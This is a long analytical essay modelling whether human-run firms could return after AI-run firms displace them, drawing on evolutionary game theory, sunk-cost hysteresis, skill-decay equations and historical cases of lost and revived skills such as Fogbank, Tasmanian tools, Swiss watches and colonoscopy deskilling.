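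In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, people play the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum with a receiver. If the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. AI agents with fixed behavior can join either the 100 human proposers or the 100 human receivers. AI receivers that reject unfair offers spread fairness much better than AI proposers that always make fair ones. When people respond only weakly to differences in payoff, one such receiver is enough to make both human groups fair. When people respond very strongly, it takes about 58 of these receivers, and adding AI proposers that make fair offers doesn't help.

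A lost strategy can return in this model through mutation, as in the regulatory model, or because people copy the AI agents, whose strategies never change. If some AI receivers insist on a fair offer, a human can learn to do so from them even when no human receiver still does. The unfair uniform states are then not strictly absorbing under imitation, although the small-mutation limit requires them to be. For firms, the equivalent would be a few human-run firms that stay human-run whatever they earn, so that founders always have one to copy.

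The third model does not allow re-entry. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) used two language models, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by exploiting a cooperative partner but both do badly if both try it. For each language model and prompt style, they collected 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. Twelve players, each aggressive, cooperative or neutral, then competed in a Moran process without mutation until only one attitude was left. They ran this process 100 times for each setting.

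In runs that start with four players of each kind, aggressive players would win a third of the time by chance alone. They won between 13% and 19% of runs with ChatGPT-4o's strategies, depending on the prompt, and 4% with Claude's strategies and the simplest prompt. They usually did better when players had a 10% chance of making the opposite move to the one they intended, and in one setting their share of wins rose from 16% to 37%. When eight of the twelve players started out aggressive, aggressive players won 66% of runs with ChatGPT-4o's strategies and the simplest prompt, about what chance alone would give. Both language models are two years old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

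As Willis and colleagues note, an attitude that has died out cannot re-emerge in their model. Their percentages are therefore chances of a permanent takeover from a given starting point, while those in the other two models are shares of time in a process that never ends. The two are easy to confuse because both look like measures of a strategy's success. In the running example, human-run firms that start from an even split have an 8% chance of winning permanently if there is no re-entry. If both types instead enter at the same low rate, an industry with the same r is all-human only 0.8% of the time.

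### Why a long-run average cannot show that a loss is irreversible

The plain copying model assumes that a loss of human-run firms is permanent, while an ergodic model assumes that they are certain to return eventually. Because these outcomes are assumed, neither model is evidence about real firms.

The stationary distribution also doesn't show how long human-run firms take to return. Allen and McAvoy (2018), in *A mathematical formalism for natural selection with arbitrary spatial and genetic structure*, describe mutation with two numbers, one for how often it happens and one for how often it produces each type. Of the two, the long-run shares in the small-mutation limit depend only on the second, but the wait for a return depends on both. If both entry rates in the running example fall from 0.1% to 0.0001%, the all-human share in this limit stays at 0.8%, while the expected wait for a full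 recovery rises from 260,000 years to 260 million.

The standard formula for return times can mislead here because it applies to an industry that is already all-human. Harper and Fryer mention that the expected number of steps before a process returns to a state is one divided by that state's long-run share. For the all-human state, this gives 126 steps, or less than thirteen years. That average includes immediate returns, since an all-human industry stays all-human on most steps. The wait of 260,000 years is for an industry that starts with no human-run firms.

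Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, observe that many biological arguments focus on stationary distributions, and study how long a process takes to get close to one. Like the stationary distribution, this mixing time doesn't measure how long human-run firms take to return. In the small-mutation limit with both entry rates at 0.1%, if an industry starts all-human, the probabilities of its two states take about 9,500 years to come within one percentage point of their long-run values. An industry that starts all-AI is already that close, because in the long run it is all-AI 99.2% of the time.

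A claim about irreversibility concerns what can happen once there are no human-run firms, within a period that people care about. The same model can be used to calculate the chance that the number of human-run firms reaches a given level by a given date. With μ at 0.1% and the AI advantage unchanged, an industry with no human-run firms has about a one in four chance of having twenty at some point in the next thousand years.

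## Estimating what return costs, and whether the cost grows with time

So far, the modeler has chosen the re-entry rate μ. In practice it would depend on money, because someone has to pay to found a human-run firm when none is left to copy. The re-entry cost K is what founding one such firm costs beyond the usual cost of opening a business. It could include training people to manage, finding suppliers who will still deal with a human-run firm, and winning customers who have got used to AI.

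### What a founder would pay

A founder can always open an AI-run firm instead, so paying K makes sense only if a human-run firm is worth at least K more to that founder. In the running example, a human-run firm is worth less on profit alone, so re-entry depends on founders who care about something besides profit or who think everyone else has misjudged human management.

Suppose that 1% of founders are like this, and that the sums they would give up follow an exponential distribution with an average of g. The share of them willing to pay K is then e^(−K/g), and

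μ = 1% · e^(−K/g).

If g is $100,000, a re-entry cost of $230,000 gives the running example's rate of 0.1%, or one attempt per century. Doubling the cost to $460,000 lowers the rate to 0.01%, or one attempt per millennium. The dollar amounts are invented, but they show how sharply the number of attempts can fall as the cost rises when only a few enthusiasts are willing to pay it.

### The bill for a full recovery

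With a 0.038% chance of a full takeover per attempt, someone who kept paying for single entrants until one succeeded would expect to spend

K / ρ_H ≈ 2,610 K,

which is about $600 million if K is $230,000. Getting back to twenty human-run firms would cost only 33 K. If founders had come to copy human-run firms 5% more readily than AI-run ones, even the full recovery would cost only 21 K.

No private founder would take on the larger cost of 2,610 K. A founder pays K and gets one firm. In a large industry, a founding leads to 210 years of human-run business, but some 200 of those years belong to imitators who paid nothing toward K. The founder whose line finally takes over also has no reason to repay the 2,609 who failed. So a recovery could be worth far more than 2,610 K to the public and still not happen.

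A government could pay for single entries, but they would still be slow. Each attempt lasts about 34 years on average, so even if a new founder started as soon as the last attempt failed, the expected wait would be close to 90,000 years. Single entries are also the most expensive method while AI-run firms are ahead. Founding fifty firms at once succeeds 8.0% of the time, which lowers the expected cost to about 620 K, and replacing all hundred firms at once would cost 100 K. These figures assume that every firm in the group costs K, although the firms could presumably share trainers and suppliers.

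### Why a passing shock can have lasting effects

The cost of coming back also affects when firms leave. Managers who know they would have to pay K to return may put up with losses for a while, whereas closures in the Moran process are random. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, worked out when a firm should enter and leave a market if it cannot recover its entry cost.

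The firm can produce at a variable cost w and sell at a price P. Entering costs K, leaving costs L, and the interest rate is ρ. If the price never changed, the rule would be simple:

enter if P > w + ρK, and leave if P < w − ρL.

When the price moves at random, Dixit treats an idle firm and an active firm as options on each other. An idle firm that enters gives up the chance to wait and see whether the price holds, and an active firm that leaves would have to pay to enter again. Both therefore have a reason to delay, so the entry price is higher and the exit price lower than in the simple rule.

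Suppose a firm has a variable cost of 1 a year, an entry cost of 4, no exit cost and an interest rate of 2.5%, and faces a price with no trend and a volatility of 10% a year. Under the simple rule, the firm enters when the price is above 1.10 and leaves when it is below 1.00. For the same values, Dixit's equations give an entry price of 1.47 and an exit price of 0.77. Between those two prices, the firm keeps doing whatever it was already doing, a dependence on the past that economists call hysteresis.

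The gap remains wide when the entry cost is small. If entering costs 0.04 instead of 4, the firm still waits for a price of about 1.07 to enter and stays until the price falls to about 0.94. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* extends the analysis to a broad class of random processes and finds that the gap tends to widen as sunk costs grow, while the effect of volatility depends on the kind of uncertainty.

Suppose the price P that customers will pay a human-run firm starts at 1.20. A price war with AI-run rivals pushes it down to 0.70 for a few years, and human-run firms exit as it falls below 0.77. P then recovers to 1.20, which would cover their variable costs again, but founders are waiting for 1.47, so nobody enters even though the price war is over.

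If a trendless price of this kind stands at 0.77, the chance that it ever reaches 1.47 is the ratio of the two, 52%. This is because a trendless price is a fair bet, and over a very long time its random percentage changes carry it toward zero unless it reaches the target first. So in nearly half of cases the human-run firm never comes back, although the rules allow it to enter at any moment and it needs no other firm to copy.

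The same gap protects human-run firms before they disappear. A higher K lowers the exit price, so managers keep their firms open longer. It also raises the entry price, so human-run firms take longer to return once they have disappeared. The replacement model includes only the second effect, so its estimate of when human-run firms die out may be too early if managers expect the bad conditions to pass.

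### When founders follow one another

Unlike Dixit's firm, which responds to a price, the buyers in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) respond to one another's choices, because each of two technologies improves as more people adopt it. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), compares this to an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough drivers happen to keep to one side, the rest do the same.

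Applied to firms, the model has founders who arrive one at a time. Half prefer human management and half prefer AI, but all of them also gain from choosing what others have chosen. Suppose a lead of 11 firms is enough to outweigh a founder's own preference. Below that, each founder follows their own preference, so the lead is equally likely to go up or down by one. Once AI-run firms lead by 11, every later founder chooses AI, even those who prefer human management. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* writes this as a Markov chain with two absorbing states. From a level start, each type is equally likely to win, and reaching a lead of 11 takes 121 founders on average, or about twelve years at ten new firms a year.

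In this absorbing state, unlike the one under the copying rule, founders can still choose human management after lock-in, and older human-run firms may still be trading. But founders prefer to go with the majority, so human-run firms disappear as they close and nobody replaces them. Arthur stresses that the winner need not be the better technology. Expectations can make lock-in worse, because a founder who expects others to choose AI has a reason to choose it early.

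Small subsidies do not undo lock-in, because the payment has to close the whole gap between the two choices, and the gap grows with every founder who joins the majority. Just after lock-in, a founder who prefers people would need compensation worth a lead of about one firm. In an industry of a hundred firms that are all AI-run, that would rise to a lead of about ninety. The cost of return would rise steeply even if people kept their management skills, but it would stop rising once every firm was AI-run, because the lead cannot exceed a hundred.

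Increasing returns are an assumption, though. Arthur finds that two competing technologies both keep a share of the market if each becomes less attractive as it spreads. The same would apply to human-run and AI-run firms where some customers pay extra for a human-run firm because such firms are scarce.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, applies the idea of lock-in to individuals who hand tasks to AI. Each person's choice is sensible given their own experience, but together the choices lower shared standards of evidence. Hila regards such states as locally stable but open to change when conditions shift, for example through institutional norms. The argument is conceptual and does not measure how hard such a change would be.

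### A cost that rises with absence

Lock-in might make K grow after human-run firms have gone. K might also grow as experienced managers retire, suppliers redesign their ordering systems for AI buyers, and customers forget what they liked about dealing with people.

Firms that stop exporting and later resume are a rough comparison. *An empirical model of sunk costs and the decision to export* (Roberts and Tybout, 1995) studied Colombian manufacturing plants from 1981 to 1989. Plants that had stopped exporting for a year could return for much less than a newcomer would pay, but after a longer absence their cost was not significantly different from a newcomer's. The published version, *The Decision to Export in Colombia* (Roberts and Tybout, 1997), confirms that sunk costs are significant and that past exporting makes exporting more likely.

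For these plants, K rose quickly and then leveled off at the cost of a first entry. But a Colombian plant that had never exported could hire people from plants that did, and foreign buyers were still there. If human-run firms went extinct, there would be none left to hire from, so K might level off much higher or keep rising.

If K keeps rising, the chance of a return keeps falling. With the exponential distribution of enthusiasts used above, a cost that rises by $5,000 a year reduces the number of willing founders by about 5% a year. Let the yearly chance of a successful return start at h and decay at rate d, so that it is h · e^(−dt) after t years. The probability that no return has happened by year T is

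exp[−(h/d) · (1 − e^(−dT))],

and as T grows this approaches exp(−h/d), the probability that human-run firms never return. For h = 2% and d = 5%, it is e^(−0.4), or 67%. Other values give:

| Starting chance of return per year | No decay | 1% decay a year | 5% decay | 10% decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0% | 61% | 90% | 95% |
| 2% | 0% | 14% | 67% | 82% |
| 10% | 0% | under 0.01% | 14% | 37% |

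No state in this model is absorbing, and a return is possible in every year. Yet with the middle values, a return never happens in two cases out of three. Most returns happen early, with a 22% chance of one within twenty years and an 11% chance of one after that. If fifty years pass without a return, the remaining chance is about 3%.

A starting chance of 2% a year is high compared with the running example. There, one attempt is made per century and 3.0% of attempts reach twenty firms, so the chance is about 0.03% a year. Permanent loss is then 99.4% likely if that chance decays by 5% a year, and still 74% likely if it decays by just 0.1% a year. When attempts are this rare, whether K rises at all matters more than how high it starts.

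The result also depends on how the decline continues. If K levels off, the yearly chance of return stops falling and a return is eventually certain. A return is also certain, though slow, if the chance falls as 2% / (1 + 0.05t) instead of exponentially. Both curves start at 2% and decline at the same initial rate, and after ten years both give an 85% chance that no return has happened, so a decade of observation could hardly tell them apart. Under the exponential decline, the chance of no return is 67% after a century and still 67% after a thousand years, so the loss is probably permanent. The slower decline gives 49% after a century and 21% after a thousand years.

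### Skill loss with two stable outcomes

Skills are the part of K for which there are explicit models. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026), a person does a long series of similar tasks and hands a share p of them to AI. The person's skill θ and the AI's skill θ_a both lie between 0 and 1. Skill grows with practice and fades with disuse, and the person delegates more whenever the AI makes smaller errors:

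dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) · [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) · [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_a)²]

Here Δ is the strength of forgetting and κ is how quickly habits change.

If the level of delegation, p, is fixed, there is only one stable outcome. With Δ = 2 and half of the tasks delegated, skill settles at one third whether the person began as a novice or an expert. If p can change, there are two stable outcomes. A person who does better than the AI delegates less, practices more and improves, ending with full skill and no delegation. A person who does worse can slide toward no skill and full delegation. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a single curve separates the starting points that lead to each outcome, so two people who start with nearly the same skill and delegation can end up at opposite outcomes. With their default values, the curve passes through a skill of 0.5 and a delegation of one third.

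A better AI moves the curve so that more starting points lead to the low-skill outcome. It also makes delegation look like the right choice for longer, because the person's results improve at first. Huang and Vishnoi present the model as qualitative and have not calibrated it, so we can't tell from it where real managers would be relative to the curve.

It also does not show that lost skill cannot return. If p is set to zero, the skill equation becomes dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)², and skill rises from any starting value above zero. It reaches one half in 5.6 units of time from 1% and in 10.2 from 0.01%, so starting with a hundredth of the skill less than doubles the wait. The low-skill outcome lasts because, in the model, someone who is worse than the AI has no reason to stop using it.

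### Is zero capability close to a point of no return?

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, make a stronger claim with a similar model. Their capability equation is

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD,

where H is human capability, D is the share of tasks delegated, α is the rate of learning and β the rate of forgetting. The small number ε, set to 0.01, is the capacity to relearn from nothing through education. As in the other model, people delegate more when AI is better than they are, and social pressure adds to this.

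Park and colleagues call zero capability "near-absorbing". They estimate that recovering from it takes about 1/(αε), which is 2,000 units of time for their α of 0.05. They write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover.

Their own equation does not support this. If people stop delegating, D is zero and the equation has an exact solution. The time from zero to half of full capability is

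ln[(0.5 + ε) / (0.5ε)] / [α(1 + ε)],

which for ε = 0.01 is about 4.6/α. With α = 0.05, that is 92 units instead of 2,000.

The figure of 1/(αε) is how long a full recovery would take if it continued at its initial speed. But people relearn faster once they have relearned a little, so H + ε grows almost exponentially at first. The same paper's sensitivity analysis reports recovery times of 77.8 units for ε = 0.01 and 28.0 for ε = 0.25. These match the exact solution for a recovery from 1% to 50% and contradict the figure of 2,000. Reducing ε a hundredfold, to 0.0001, only doubles the recovery time from zero.

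Slow learning could still make recovery take centuries. When Park and colleagues fit their equation to school test scores, they get an α of 0.013 a year, with a plausible range from 0.008 to 0.038. At that rate, capability would take about 350 years to rise from zero to half, with a range from 120 to 570. But with the β from the same fit, ten years of complete delegation would reduce capability by only 4%. A country at the average level of 2003 would recover that loss through practice in about eight years, so the claim about a decade of delegation fails here too.

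Continued delegation is a stronger barrier to relearning. At the paper's baseline values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03), capability settles at 41% if people delegate half of their tasks and at 0.2% if they delegate nine tenths. It can grow from a low level only if they do more than about three eighths of the work themselves. At full delegation people learn nothing, whatever the value of ε. Both models also imply that once AI is as good as a fully skilled person, being both skilled and independent is no longer a stable state. People could still relearn, but they would need a reason to practice something that AI did at least as well.

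### What school test scores can show

The main empirical support in *The enrichment paradox* comes from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues use 102 mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with each country's internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The equation has three parameters and accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores.

The fit is less impressive than it looks. National scores differ far more between countries than they change within one, so a model that starts each country at its own level already captures most of the variation. Park and colleagues count the rival models' separate intercepts as parameters, but not the fifteen starting levels in their own. Their equation scores 521 on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, compared with 541 for straight lines and 547 for exponential decay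 (lower is better). Counting the starting levels would add about 69 to their equation's score and put it last, although fitting those levels freely would offset some of that increase.

The scores also provide little evidence about collapse. On the model's scale, the OECD average fell from 0.64 to 0.60, so the data come from a range where zero capability and the value of ε hardly matter. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

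The fit looks worse with newer results. According to OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026), mathematics scores fell by a record 15 points between 2018 and 2022, then by another 9 points between 2022 and 2025. With the fitted β of 0.004 a year, even complete delegation could lower the average by only about eight points in the first period and six in the second. Either something else contributed, such as the pandemic, or AI erodes skills faster than the internet did.

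The comparison between countries is somewhat more favorable. OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* reports that mathematics scores fell by 22 points in OECD countries and by 8 elsewhere between 2015 and 2025. This is consistent with a stronger effect where adoption is higher, but the two groups of countries differ in many other ways. OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* also reports that science scores did not change between 2022 and 2025 while reading scores fell by about 14 points, even though the same students had the same access to technology in all three subjects.

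### How skill loss feeds into the price of return

Running a business is a different skill from school mathematics, and trained adults may learn it much faster than a nation's average score can rise. If α were, for illustration, 0.5 a year for trainee managers, rebuilding half of full capability from zero would take about nine years. A founder who paid ten trainees $50,000 a year each over that time would spend about $4.6 million, while AI-run rivals would need no trainees. This expense would be part of K, and it gives a founder good reason to keep delegating.

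The equation also indicates that this part of K eventually grows roughly linearly with absence. Under full delegation, capability decays exponentially, and the time needed to rebuild it depends on its logarithm. Once capability is well below one half, each additional year of absence therefore adds roughly β/α years of retraining, or 0.6 years at the baseline values. If enthusiasts are exponentially distributed, a linear rise in training cost makes the yearly chance of return decay exponentially.

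That rise stops once capability falls below ε, because ε represents what books, schools and records preserve even if nobody practices. From then on, the retraining time stays near 4.6/α, the yearly chance of return stops falling, and a return becomes certain if nothing else changes. If ε were zero, the training cost would keep rising and the loss would be permanent with probability exp(−h/d). ε matters mainly because it limits the training cost. Whether a real body of skill has such a limit depends on how much of it people can relearn without teachers.

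## Checking the cost estimates against practices that were lost and revived

Nobody has yet had to refound human-run firms in an industry that had lost them all, so we have no direct measurement of K, the re-entry cost. The nearest evidence comes from other skills that people lost or almost lost. A few of these cases include a figure for what it cost to revive the skill. Others indicate how fast a skill fades, or what has to survive for people to relearn it.

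### Relearning a process that almost nobody remembered

Fogbank is a material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that the US Navy carries on submarines. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that when the government needed more Fogbank, the plant that had made it in the 1980s had been shut since the 1990s and only a small pilot plant was still standing. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who knew how to run it had retired or left.

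The NNSA recognized this in 2000 as one of the biggest risks in refurbishing the W76. It planned to build a new plant, relearn the process in the pilot plant in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, and the pilot work paused when the money went to other weapons. The agency also dropped the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again, although its review of an earlier warhead program had warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. In March 2007 the final batches turned out to have problems, and the first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year behind schedule.

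The overrun came to $69 million. Of this, the NNSA spent $22 million on fixing the production process, $23 million on developing a substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping an assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited. The total leaves out what the NNSA had always planned to spend on the new plant, so in that respect it understates the cost of return. But it may include waste, since GAO thought better management might have avoided the overrun.

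The $22 million is the most relevant part for human-run firms, because it paid for relearning. Almost no private founder would pay that much. If enthusiasts would give up $100,000 on average, as in the earlier example, the share willing to spend $22 million is practically zero. The NNSA could pay because it had a government budget and a committed customer in the Navy, which preferred Fogbank to any substitute because of the material's record in nuclear tests. The founder of a human-run firm might have to win back customers as well as relearn the work.

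Better records might not have been enough. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that nuclear weapons depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. In an article for The Independent, they recalled that physicists in the wartime Manhattan Project expected the bomb to be easy to build once they had the plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task would be too simple. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

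MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be uninvented. A government that wanted them again would have to reinvent much of the work, although it would know that such weapons are possible. The future founder of a human-run firm would be in a similar position, knowing that people once ran companies but perhaps having nobody to learn from.

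Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that the way to make disarmament as irreversible as possible is to take apart a whole system of materials, skills, meanings and institutions, and to set up new forms of governance. If firms are similar, losing management skills alone would raise K, but return would become nearly impossible only if suppliers, business law and customers' expectations changed too. Competition from AI-run firms could change all of these without anyone intending it, though not necessarily at the same speed.

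### Losing skills because too few people share them

The clearest candidate for a loss that was never reversed is much older. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that the islanders then gradually lost some of their most complex skills. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people on the mainland had hundreds more. Bone tools had disappeared about 3,500 years earlier. Fish bones vanish from the archaeological record about 3,800 years ago, although fish had probably supplied a fifth of the islanders' meat. Nobody had resumed fishing by the eighteenth century, and Tasmanians refused the fish Europeans offered them, so if they had once fished, they had lost the demand for fish as well as the skill.

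Henrich explains such losses with a model of imperfect copying. In each generation, N learners all try to imitate the most skilled person. Their most likely result is a skill that is lower by α, but results vary with a spread of β, so a few learners surpass the person they copied. The average skill z then changes per generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second grows with N because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who does exceptionally well, whom the next generation can copy. Skill improves only if

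N > e^(α/β − 0.577).

A skill that is hard to copy has a high α/β and needs many learners. The table applies this threshold to an industry where, for illustration, each human-run firm has twenty managers who can all learn from one another:

| Difficulty of copying (α/β) | Learners needed | Human-run firms needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 1 |
| 5 | 84 | 5 |
| 7 | 616 | 31 |
| 8 | 1,674 | 84 |

Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 learners. By this formula, they could keep improving a skill with a ratio of 7, but a skill with a ratio of 8 would slowly decline to a simpler version. This would explain why stone tools got somewhat better while bone tools disappeared.

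If management works like this, K starts to rise long before the last human-run firm closes. In the bottom row, an industry of a hundred human-run firms can sustain its managers' skills, but those skills begin to decline once seventeen firms have become AI-run. The remaining human-run firms would then perform worse, which would raise r and speed up their extinction. A lone founder with twenty managers could sustain only skills with a ratio below about 3.6. Managers also learn from other industries and from books, so the real thresholds are probably lower.

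Researchers dispute both the model and the history. Vaesen and three co-authors (2016) reject population size as an explanation for past changes in cultural complexity. An archaeological review cited in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) found that after their isolation, Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but made more complex stone tools, clothes and canoes. Henrich himself reports a suggestion that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case Tasmanians may never have fished. Other archaeologists think they gave up fishing because seals and seabirds were a better source of food. If they chose to stop for that reason, the case provides no evidence about the cost of starting again.

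Henrich answers this last objection by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which is colder and also has seals and seabirds. People there fished with nets, baited lines and barbed spears. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison weakens the argument from climate, but it cannot separate the effect of population size from that of outside contact.

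Evidence for the general theory is mixed. The 2019 paper also reports an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing earlier ones. Planes flew farther over successive generations when each person saw one earlier plane, but not when they saw two or four, perhaps because more examples overloaded their memory. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) shows that population size matters much less in such models under a different definition of complexity. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* mentions anthropological evidence of small populations that maintain very complex technologies. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) supports the theory, finding that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits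 among 40 farming and herding groups.

So Tasmania is weak evidence that a complex skill can disappear for thousands of years. Even if Henrich is right, the islanders had no writing and, for ten thousand years, no neighbors to learn from, whereas human-run firms would leave behind accounts, manuals, business-school cases and probably human-run firms in other countries. According to Henrich, European practices spread fast when outsiders reached Tasmania.

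### Swiss watches came back as luxuries

Mechanical watches seemed finished in 1983, fourteen years after the first quartz watch went on sale. Raffaelli (2013), in *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field*, reports that Switzerland's share of world watch exports had fallen within a decade from 55% to about 30% by value, and from 45% to 10% by number of watches. Commoncog's *How Swatch Saved the Swiss Watch Industry From The Quartz Crisis* reports that employment fell from 89,000 to 33,000 between 1970 and 1985, and that the two largest watch groups were insolvent by the start of the 1980s. By 2008, Switzerland again had 55% of world watch exports by value, and mechanical watches earned more than 70% of the industry's revenue.

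There was no such recovery in the number of watches. Switzerland made 26.1 million of the roughly 1.2 billion watches produced in 2008, about 2%, and only 4.3 million of those were mechanical. The average export price was $2,612 for a Swiss mechanical watch and $2 for a watch from China. Quartz watches were more accurate, so buyers now valued mechanical ones for their craftsmanship and status instead. If human-run firms came back in the same way, they would be a few businesses charging high prices to customers who wanted people in charge. They would hardly show up in a model that counts firms, although they might earn a large share of an industry's revenue.

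It is also a case of near-extinction. Mechanical watches still appeared in 8% of the Swiss advertisements that Raffaelli sampled for 1984, and there were still watchmakers and well-known brands. Nobody had to start a mechanical watch company when none existed, so nobody had to pay the full K. Raffaelli does not estimate the cost of the revival either, but part of the money came from the rival technology. Swatch, a cheap quartz watch launched in 1983 as a fashion item, succeeded and gave the industry the cash and distribution network to reinvest in mechanical watches. An owner of profitable AI-run firms could similarly finance human-run ones, if those firms had customers.

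Raffaelli attributes the revival to the industry changing what a watch stood for. Among 700 Swiss advertisements from 1970 to 2008, the share mentioning the company's founding rose from 5% before 1983 to 28% after 1990, and the share claiming status or exclusivity rose from 18% to 57%. This is consistent with advertisers creating the new demand, but also with advertisers noticing that rich customers had begun to buy mechanical watches again. The journal version, *Technology Reemergence* (2018), presents the revival as a case of creating new value for an old technology. That would be a way to lower r for human-run firms, whereas the Fogbank program spent money to overcome a high K.

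### Does skill return when the AI is switched off?

Medicine has the best measurements of what happens to experts who work with AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that introduced software for spotting polyps in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. In examinations without AI, the doctors' adenoma detection rate (the share of examinations in which they found at least one precancerous growth) fell from 28.4% in the three months before the software arrived to 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

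If forgetting caused all of this, the doctors lost skill at a rate of about 0.95 a year, over 200 times the β that Park and colleagues fitted to school test scores. Doctors with an average of 28 years' experience are unlikely to have forgotten so much in three months, especially as they still did almost half their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors relied on the software and became less attentive without it. A lapse of attention should be much easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

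Something other than AI may have caused some of the fall. The study was observational, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022. As a result, the centers took more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the second period, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before. Either the software was little help or something else, such as a change in patients or workload, lowered detection rates. The fall in unaided detection remained after statistical adjustment for patients' age and sex, but the adjustment could not account for everything that changed.

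A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 took the AI away again. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
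|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse after AI than before it. The experienced doctors did not change significantly either. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling like that in Poland may fade once the AI is gone. But they did not test the doctors without AI during the middle phase, so the doctors may have lost skill and recovered it, or may never have lost any. The margin of error also allows for a fall from 28.3% to about 23% among the experienced doctors, almost as large as the Polish one. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than thirty examinations in the last phase.

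The other evidence from colonoscopy is mostly reassuring. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* comments on a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years after the software was introduced. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI did better in later examinations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found only one study, the Polish one, with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill.

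All these doctors kept doing colonoscopies while they used AI. In the skill equations, their level of delegation was well below one, because the software only marked suspicious spots on a screen. An owner who leaves a company to AI for twenty years gets no such practice. The trials suggest that K stays low while people work alongside AI, but they did not test what happens after people stop working altogether.

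### People who never learn the work

Skills may return quickly to experts who have grown careless, but not to people who never acquired them. Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, some of whom could use GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, while practicing mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse on a later exam where no one could use it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm on the exam. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* cites the result as a warning about unrestricted access.

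The exams tested material that the students had just practiced, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could catch up later, or at what cost. It does suggest that how trainees use AI matters more than whether they use it, which fits the good results of doctors who trained with polyp-detection software.

Trainees also need a job to learn in. Companies that give beginners' work to AI may stop hiring beginners long before they replace senior managers.

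A gap in hiring affects K only after a delay. Suppose people join firms at 25, become senior managers at 40 and retire at 65. If firms stop hiring beginners, the number of senior managers stays the same for fifteen years, so counting them would not reveal the problem during that time. The number then falls steadily and reaches zero forty years after hiring stopped. Once firms resumed hiring, they would need fifteen years to produce the first new senior manager. The models of skill loss leave out this delay because in them capability declines from the moment people delegate.

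So far, companies that change their minds can still find people to hire. In early 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and that Klarna would recruit people again so that customers could always reach a person. Klarna was a human-run firm throughout, since people decided both to automate and to reverse course. It also hired from a labor market where many people had customer-service experience, so its costs are weak evidence about K in an industry where nobody has managed a firm for decades.

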